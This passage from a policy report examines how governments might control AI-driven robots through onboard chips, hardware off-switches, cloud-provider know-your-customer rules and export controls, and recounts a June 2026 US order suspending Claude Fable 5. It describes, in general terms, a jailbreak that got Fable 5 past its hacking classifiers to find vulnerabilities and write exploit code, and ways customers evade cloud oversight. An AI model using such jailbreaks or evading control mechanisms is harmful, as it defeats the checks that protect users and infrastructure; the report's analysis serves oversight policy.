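Onboard computers are getting better. Chiam and colleagues report that the memory of Nvidia's robot computers has doubled with each recent generation, from 32 to 64 to 128 gigabytes. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, Helix's original planning layer takes up about 14 gigabytes and DreamZero about 28, so both fit easily into a Thor's 128 gigabytes. DreamZero's only problem on a Thor is that it runs too slowly. The next generations of robot chips will probably be made with more advanced manufacturing processes, which should make them faster.

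Models that do a given job may also get smaller. Google had a weaker local version of its first robot model within three months. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written control code with a balance network of 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Some customers need an onboard model even if it performs worse. Chiam and colleagues acknowledge that the cloud isn't an option where the connection is poor, which rules it out for many mines, ships and farms. Armed forces have an even stronger reason to avoid it, because an enemy can jam a radio link. A military robot that stops when it loses contact with a server is easy to defeat, so armed forces will probably be willing to pay for powerful onboard computers. If they are, some of the most dangerous robots would lack a point of control in the cloud, and the onboard technology might later spread to civilian robots.

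However, the best models may grow as fast as the chips do. Most leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. A model with one trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, would need 500 gigabytes, almost four times the memory of a Thor. Chiam and colleagues consider it an open question whether robot models will gain as much from size as language models have, since data about physical movement is scarce and expensive to collect. Google's result with Argon suggests that a large general model is already useful for refusing dangerous requests, but it isn't evidence about manual skill.

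Chip economics may also favour the cloud. Robots that share a data-centre chip can need less silicon each than robots with their own, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to put data centres first. Chiam and colleagues estimate its gross margin in the mid-to-high 70s per cent on data-centre GPUs and in the mid-60s on robot computers. Both products now compete for the same advanced manufacturing lines, though this isn't much of an obstacle at today's volumes.

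Both sets of arguments can be right, because a model provider can lose control of any fixed ability and may still control the newest ones. Suppose a hosted model can unload a dishwasher *g* years before a model small enough to run on a robot can. During those *g* years, the provider can withdraw the ability from everyone. After that, anyone who has the onboard model can keep the ability for as long as the hardware lasts. The same then happens with the next ability, perhaps cooking a whole meal. If *g* stays about the same, the provider loses control of each ability in turn, but there is always a newer one that only the hosted model has.

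Nobody has measured *g* well. Google released its first local model three months after its first hosted one, but the local model was weaker, so matching the hosted one must have taken longer. At Figure, *g* is roughly zero because the company puts its best model in the robot. Figure still needs a lot of computing power to develop the next model. It trained the balance layer in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. A government could delay the next Helix by denying Figure access to data centres, but the robots already in people's kitchens would keep working.

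Controlling access to the newest models is most useful against dangers that only those models create. For instance, Google tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on handling liquids with a pipette, and a regulator might reasonably want to know who is using a robot that does skilled laboratory work. Such control is much less useful against someone who wants a robot to carry a bomb into a building, because that doesn't require the best model. An owner who loses access can also often go back to last year's onboard model, so the threat of losing access may make a business obey a rule, but cutting it off won't stop a robot.

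### Location checks and off-switches in the chip

If a robot has no cloud link to cut, a government might want the chip itself to limit what the robot does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and grades how close each one is to use. Mechanisms graded "currently deployable" have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

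The table gives Ansari's grades for the mechanisms most relevant here. The last column applies them to a robot with an onboard model. This is an inference, since Ansari writes mainly about data centres.

| Mechanism | Ansari's grade | Effect on a robot with an onboard model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies refuse service | Currently deployable | None while the robot works without the cloud |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable | Limit who can buy the chip, but not its later use |
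| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Could find robots at a known site, but is impractical for homes |
| Software check of a chip's location | Near-term | Shows roughly where the chip is, if it is online |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Requires R&D | Could stop a robot whose licence runs out |
| Remote slowdown or disablement | Requires R&D, and politically speculative | Could do the same, or make the robot too slow to use |

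In a location check, a server at a known place times how long a chip takes to answer a message. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Using several servers in different places narrows the possible area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

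The method works well for a chip with a fast, steady connection. A robot on a busy wireless network might take 20 milliseconds longer to respond, which would raise the distance limit from 1,500 to 4,500 kilometres, too large to tell most countries apart. Repeating the measurement would help, since the fastest response counts. But the check achieves nothing for a robot that stays offline unless the chip also stops working when its location can't be verified.

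Built-in off-switches rely on the same idea that a machine should stop when it no longer receives a signal. In the most detailed design that Ansari describes, a chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs to work. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes and is refilled by a licence with a valid digital signature. If the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuitry and the chip stops working. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Space on the chip therefore isn't the problem. In another scheme, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

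This could in theory control a robot that never sends its images or instructions anywhere. But the robot would again depend on an outside body, this time for licences. If licences lasted a month, a dangerous robot might keep running for weeks after the decision to stop it, while hour-long licences would mean that every long network failure disabled harmless robots as well. Armed forces would be unlikely to accept either if a foreign government issued the licences. Ansari regards this kind of objection as the main obstacle to remote disablement, because whoever holds the authority could use it against other states.

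Disabling a robot's chip is also more dangerous than disabling a server's. The server's users get an error message, but a humanoid that loses its balance controller may fall on someone. If Helix 02's balance layer were using most of a chip's capacity and the chip dropped to 1% of its speed, the layer's 1,000 updates a second would fall to about ten. The off-switch would therefore have to trigger a safe stop before disabling the chip. The designs Ansari describes are for chips that don't control moving machines.

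Ansari uses the H100 as the main example and mentions smaller devices only briefly. Ansari suggests that one of Arm's security technologies might help to monitor models on devices outside data centres, but protections that work in a data centre may not work elsewhere, and researchers keep finding flaws in the versions for small devices. A robot's owner can also open it and work on the chip for as long as necessary.

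Even for data-centre chips, new hardware controls would take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a built-in meter for computing, and another four years before enough chips have it. If chip makers had begun in April 2026, enough chips would have the meter between late 2031 and 2034. Off-switches for robot chips might take about as long, and would not affect robots people had already bought.

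## The proposal to regulate AI through cloud companies

Off-switches built into robot chips are years away, but cloud companies can already refuse a customer or cut one off. Some researchers therefore want governments to enforce rules on AI through these companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work, using banks and airlines as models. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and block illicit payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them. Few companies rent out enough chips for the most advanced AI models, so a regulator would have only a few to supervise.

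The proposal is about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and the few large companies that can build or deploy it. Applying the proposal to robots is an inference, and how well it would work depends mostly on what a cloud company can find out about its customers.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles:

- As securers, they protect a customer's model and data against theft and sabotage.
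- As record keepers, they store information about who rented which chips and when, so that investigators can later trace an AI system to the people behind it.
- As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether the customer's work matches what it has declared.
- As enforcers, they limit or withdraw computing power when a customer breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues note that a provider can act on a violation it didn't detect itself, using information from others, such as the police. This would be useful for regulating robots, because the people who see a robot hurt someone will usually be near the robot and far from the data centre.

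The roles differ in how feasible they are today. Providers already keep detailed records and can easily close an account. Their security is good enough against opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not against hackers who work for a state. An attacker who takes over the server that runs a robot's action layer can move the robot's arms.

Most providers also cannot enforce rules against one particular model, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to find it. If a robotics company serves 500 robots through one account, the compute provider can stop all of them or none.

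Heim and colleagues also suggest milder measures, such as reducing a customer's computing power during an investigation. This may be reasonable for a chatbot, which would answer more slowly, but it could be hazardous for a robot. In the test by Chiam and colleagues, a chip that served seven DreamZero robots needed about 0.23 seconds per request. At half speed, seven requests would take about 3.2 seconds, so each robot would alternate between moving for 1.6 seconds and stopping for 1.6 seconds. A regulator would do better to order a safe stop.

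### What a provider can infer without reading the data

Compute providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, and Heim and colleagues don't want to change that. They argue that providers can still work out how much computing a customer uses ("compute accounting") and what type of work the customer is running ("workload classification"), mostly from data they already collect.

Compute accounting starts with the bill. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, which is 720,000 chip-hours. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so the customer can't have used more than

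720,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

The true figure will be lower, because chips rarely run at full speed. But customers can't easily fake the upper limit, because they can only reduce the chip-hours on their bill by renting fewer.

Workload classification relies on differences in how training and inference use chips. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A model that serves users has to receive requests and send answers all the time. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

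The table lists the data that a provider might use. The last column is an inference about a customer who runs a robot model on rented chips.

| Data | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? | What it would reveal about a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Often, with false details | Who runs the model, but perhaps not who owns the robot |
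| Chips and hours on the bill | Amount of computing | Hardly | Steady use of one or a few chips |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Training or inference | Partly, but the work slows down | Inference |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Training or inference, in more detail | Partly, but the work slows down | Perhaps the kind of model |
| Code and data | What the model is doing | The provider normally can't see it | That the outputs move a machine |

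Classification is also error-prone. Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using technical data from a collection of over 3,000 workloads. But most such studies used workloads the researchers had run themselves on a few hardware set-ups, and real customers' workloads vary more. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

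Errors would be a bigger problem for anyone looking for robots, because robots are rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 inference customers, of whom 100 serve robots, and a classifier misclassifies 5% of each group. The classifier would find 95 of the 100, but also flag almost 5,000 customers who have no robots.

Heim and colleagues therefore propose combining classifiers with questions to customers. The provider would first verify the identity of anyone who wants hardware that can efficiently train a frontier model. It would then ask what the hardware is for, compare the answer with the technical data, and investigate doubtful cases.

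### Identity checks above a threshold

The identity check comes from an earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which recommended that the US government introduce a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for cloud companies. At the time, no US law required these companies to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI chips. Under the scheme, they would check identities, keep records, report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse service to anyone the government bars.

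The scheme would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim define as a total number of operations. They use this measure mainly because models that take more operations to train are typically more capable, and because providers can easily convert the chip-hours on their bills into operations. The government would have to revise the threshold regularly, since better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations.

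A threshold like this excludes nearly every customer. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A customer with 1,000 H100 GPUs would need more than three years to perform that many.

Egan and Heim prefer controlling cloud access to controlling chip sales. A government can't take back a chip after export or decide what its owner does with it, but a cloud provider can restrict or end remote access at any time. This also applies to rented chips that run robots, so a government could in principle act through the provider to stop a robot that is already in someone's kitchen.

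### Why a robot would probably go unnoticed

The scheme would miss robots because it is designed to detect large training runs. Egan and Heim explicitly exclude inference, although they mention it as a possible subject for later policy. Heim and colleagues cover inference, but only on a large scale.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 runs on one H100. Even if the threshold covered inference, that chip would need about 3,000 years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. Training a robot model probably stays below the threshold too, because robot models are much smaller than the largest language models. A fleet of a million DreamZero robots would certainly be visible to the cloud provider, because it would need about 143,000 chips. But the provider would see only a very large inference service, and might mistake it for a chatbot.

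The robot's owner may not be a customer of the cloud company. Suppose a café leases a robot from a manufacturer. The manufacturer buys access to a planning model from a model provider, which rents its chips from a cloud company. Even a perfect identity check by the cloud company would identify only the model provider. Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell access to a ready-made model from their definition of a compute provider, though they add that similar methods could help governments regulate such companies. Physical Intelligence's planned API would fall under this exclusion.

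A provider might still guess from the traffic that a customer is running a robot. A robot sends a steady stream of images and gets little data back, whereas most chatbot users send and receive text. But a service that monitors security camera footage would produce much the same pattern, so the provider would have to ask the customer.

The gap matters less when one company fills several roles. Google runs its robot models in its own data centres, so it knows which of its customers have robots. Heim and colleagues would also apply their rules to companies that use their own chips, so that these companies couldn't avoid oversight by having no outside provider.

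### Duties that would reveal a robot

The simplest extra duty would be a declaration of use. Heim and colleagues already want large customers to state what they intend to do with their hardware. A government could extend this to anyone who rents AI chips or buys access to a hosted model, and ask whether the outputs control a physical machine, how many machines there are, and where they operate. Criminals would lie, but companies that care about their reputation would mostly tell the truth, and a false answer would give the provider grounds to close the account.

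Model providers can check the answers better than compute providers can, since they receive the robot's images and instructions. A government could require them to identify their own customers and record which ones have robots. Compute providers could write the same requirement into their terms of service. If a model provider then refused to cut off a dangerous robot, the regulator could turn to the compute provider, but cutting off the model provider would probably cut off its other customers too. A government can also go straight to a model provider, as the US government did with its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

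Registration would make robots easier to trace. Each robot could have a visible number and a secret key in its hardware, and a public register could list its owner and its model provider. The robot would sign its requests with the key, and the model provider would refuse requests without a valid signature. After an accident, an inspector could read the number, look up the provider and ask it to stop that robot. Without registration, the inspector might first have to search the robot's software to find where it sends its images.

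An owner could get round this by using a registered robot's key for another robot. Registration would also not cover the factory that runs 56 robots from its own server, or a robot that carries an open-weight model, unless the law required owners to register those too. Even then, registration would only identify the robots, because there would be no provider to stop them.

Registering every toy that uses a hosted model would be excessive. A government could set the threshold by the number of robots in a fleet, or by the weight and force of each robot. Both measures are more relevant to the danger than the number of computing operations. A heavy robot can crush someone's hand even if it needs very little computing.

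### How US law has changed

Unlike these duties, US rules on cloud access are mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced AI on American chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. For example, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre (Tan, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026).

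Executive Order 14110 was a first step towards know-your-customer (KYC) rules. It required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule also drew on an order from Trump's first term, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis.

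A week before the revocation, the outgoing Biden administration had announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide controls on advanced chips and took limited steps towards controlling cloud access. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule.

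Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it regulates exports. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November 2026, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

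The Act would not restrict anything by itself. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that BIS would have to decide which items, countries and uses to cover. Since export controls apply to software as well as chips, BIS could perhaps require a licence for foreign robots to use a model on an American server. But the Act concerns access by foreign persons, so it would give BIS no power over an American who uses an American cloud to run a robot in Ohio.

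The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the Act. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The limit applies to computing power available at one time, whereas the threshold in Executive Order 14110 applied to the total operations in a training run.

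Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are central to the new rule. Legal 500 reports that suppliers have to find out whether a data centre checks who owns its customers, and that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs permission if it later starts using them for restricted customers, including those who get access through an intermediary. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

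It isn't clear that BIS has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly doubts this. A company that loses business because of the rule may well challenge it in court.

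For robots, the limit is high. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at about 750 H100s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. If those more advanced chips are similar to the B300 and each serves seven DreamZero robots, a Chinese company could run about 2,300 robots from a data centre in Malaysia without reaching the limit. It could run many more with a model that lets more robots share each chip. Above the limit, the data centre needs a licence to continue and depends on American suppliers for its next chips, so BIS could make it hard for the company to keep its fleet running, but this would be a slow way to deal with one dangerous robot.

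The rule already requires some companies to report how they use computing power. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, but companies that rely on this exemption have to report it to BIS. The government could also ask companies whether they use rented chips to control robots.

### Privacy and constitutional limits

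Cloud customers may not want their provider to monitor them for the government. Heim and colleagues reply that providers would mostly use records they already keep, and that the scheme would cover a few large companies. They note that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation protect personal data much more strictly than data about companies.

The reply is weaker for robots in homes. Even without images, a log of when a kitchen robot uses its server would show roughly when the family eats and when they go on holiday. A register would show which houses contain a machine with cameras. A government could reduce the intrusion by leaving the logs with the provider, requiring a warrant to read them, and setting a date for deleting them. The register needs to list only the robot's number, its owner and its provider.

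Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, though they technically can, and that US surveillance law lets the government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. The owner of a German factory whose robots run on an American cloud might also reasonably worry about who can see the production line.

The US Constitution probably allows the government to require companies to keep records, but limits how the government can get them. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks keep records and report certain transactions. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. In *Carpenter v. United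 States* (2018), it held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Detailed logs of a household robot could raise similar concerns. None of these cases involved cloud computing, so it is uncertain how a court would rule.

Cutting off a robot would raise due process concerns because it would deprive owners of the use of something they paid for. Owners would normally be entitled to notice and a hearing first. In some emergencies, courts allow the government to hold the hearing after it acts, and a robot that is hurting people would probably qualify.

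### Shell companies and split workloads

Customers can hide behind shell companies, and Tan adds that they can conceal their location with virtual private networks. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, where a bank may commission an investigation into who ultimately owns a high-risk customer. Such an investigation is affordable for a customer who rents ten thousand chips, but makes no sense for one who rents a single GPU for a few dollars an hour, which may be all a robot needs.

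Using a robot makes it harder to stay hidden, because a robot is a physical object that someone had to build, deliver and put to work at an address. Police who find a dangerous robot can seize it without knowing who pays for its server, and its serial number may lead them to the buyer.

Customers can also split their work among several providers so that each part stays below the threshold. People do the same with banks when they break up a large payment to avoid a report, which is known as structuring. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard format so that a regulator can add up the parts. The November 2026 rule also treats linked data centres as one.

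Splitting work across accounts and providers makes training less efficient, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data and normally need to be close together. It has almost no effect on robot inference. A fleet of 500 robots could use 500 accounts with ten providers, and every robot would work as well as before. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this unless it fell to a single chip, and it would then cover a huge number of harmless customers. Registering the robots would be more effective, because using more accounts wouldn't change how many robots there are.

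### Foreign clouds and the geography of data centres

A customer who dislikes one country's rules can rent chips in another. Operators of robots with a remote planning layer could often do this quite easily. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a server 5,000 kilometres away takes at least 50 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a model that chooses a new subtask every few seconds.

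Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The US government's alternative is to apply its rules to American chips wherever they are used. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia has to follow the November 2026 rule because it uses American technology and wants to buy more. This influence weakens as other suppliers improve, and Tan warns that strict controls could push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips. The approach also works only for customers who need a lot of advanced hardware. Someone who needs only one GPU to run a robot could run some VLAs on an ordinary gaming computer.

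A country could instead regulate the robots within its borders by allowing the sale only of those whose model provider has agreed to obey local stop orders. Some countries similarly require foreign companies to appoint a local representative. This rule would cover robots from mainstream manufacturers, but an owner who installs different software could still connect the robot to a server abroad.

Data centres are spread unevenly, so some governments would gain much more from cloud control than others. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that most cloud companies are in the United States. Japan and several countries in Southeast Asia host large numbers of advanced chips, some for Chinese customers. Tan reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Many other countries have few such data centres or none. If their hospitals and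 warehouses come to depend on robots whose planning layer runs abroad, a foreign government could order those robots to stop, while their own government would have to ask a foreign company for help. These countries have good reason to prefer robots that carry their own model, even if those robots are less capable.

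## The June 2026 order that switched off Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government bypassed the cloud companies and ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its new models. Less than five hours later, no customer anywhere could use either model.

The order affected Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, models that answer questions and write software. Officials were worried about hacking, and the order had nothing to do with robots. But a robot could use a model like Fable 5 as its planning layer, and the shutdown would have cut off that robot along with every other user.

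### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking attempts.

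Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

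Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline of the next day, drawn from sources on both sides. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to a source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat they didn't describe. Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

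Unlike the phone calls, the letter had legal force. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also applied inside the United States because, as the law firm Steptoe explains, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. It therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

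### One order, every customer

Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

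Anthropic is an interested party, because a total shutdown made the order look more drastic. But the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) accepts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, and Herrera and Nolan report the same.

Anthropic was able to control access to Mythos much more selectively. Herrera and Nolan cite a source close to Anthropic who said that the government had asked it several weeks earlier to cut off one telecommunications company, and that it quickly did so. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the order on 26 June. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed off. It could do this because it had identified and vetted those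 customers.

A provider's ability to stop one customer depends on what it already knows about its customers. If Anthropic had known which accounts served robots, and where, it could have stopped one fleet without affecting the others. Even then, an order based on nationality would be hard to apply, because the robot's owner, the account holder and the person talking to the robot may be three different people. If a Canadian tourist orders coffee from a café robot in Ohio, it isn't obvious whose nationality counts.

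### The government's case

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, publicly gave a fuller account, which Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" (quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*).

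If officials were right about the danger, they had good reason to hurry. A hostile intelligence service with a working jailbreak could attack banks or power grids while they deliberated, whereas the government could undo a mistaken shutdown in a few weeks, as it eventually did. Support for the order also crossed party lines. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration.

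Anthropic had also spent months warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that this is in tension with the company's claim that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak exposed only a small, harmless part of what the model can do. Anthropic says this is what happened, but officials had to decide within a day whether to believe it.

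In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, gave the department's account to a committee of the House of Representatives. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said it was based on a risk evaluation. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. It is unclear from his answer what CAISI had found by 12 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which, if accurate, makes the emergency harder to explain.

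### Other models could do the same, including one that anyone can download

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

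Some outsiders reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending their own systems. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* describes an open letter in which more than 100 security experts and executives argued that other models, including Kimi, were also good at finding such flaws. These outside views are better evidence than the company's word alone, but Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and signing a letter is weaker evidence than repeating the tests.

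Kimi K2.7 matters more here than the American models. Lutnick could have sent OpenAI the same letter, but no letter would affect the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded. If Anthropic's results are right, the order took the disputed ability away from Fable 5's customers and left it with anyone who had Kimi and a server that could run it.

The order could still have been useful. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and officials may have feared that the next jailbreak would unlock abilities that no downloadable model had. But withdrawing Fable 5 seems to have done very little to deny people the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

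### No hearing and no published standard

Anthropic didn't dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it argued that any block should go through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It complained that the letter contained no details of the threat and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it now needs a licence for something. S&P Global reports that Kessler confirmed other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that such letters don't require the formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence applications do. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports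 to China, but never with anything like this breadth.

The order's breadth also raised doubts about its legality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries to restrict all foreigners, and doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but criticises the lack of standards. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the opposing argument that these controls have always covered software and other intangible technology.

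Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued the government over the order on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). The case might have settled whether the order was lawful, but the company dropped it once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government could therefore issue a similar order again, and nobody knows whether it would survive a legal challenge.

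Some critics suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Mishcon de Reya reports that a federal judge found those measures seemed designed to punish Anthropic. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order, and an official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. Without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether that was the real reason for singling out one company. The same would be true of an order against a company that hosts robot models.

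### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that he recorded Anthropic's commitments in a new letter: to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane criticises the lack of any criteria for doing so, and of any right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also points out that Anthropic's customers had no say at any stage.

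On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. But when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't cooperate voluntarily. The threat of another letter may therefore work much like a licence in practice.

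Claude Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also blocks more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints about restrictions on coding and basic biology questions. The government had thus used its power to stop the model as leverage to change its behaviour. A robot owner who relied on the model as a planner would have to test the robot again, because the planner they had tested in early June would no longer be the one giving it instructions.

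### What a robot would have lost

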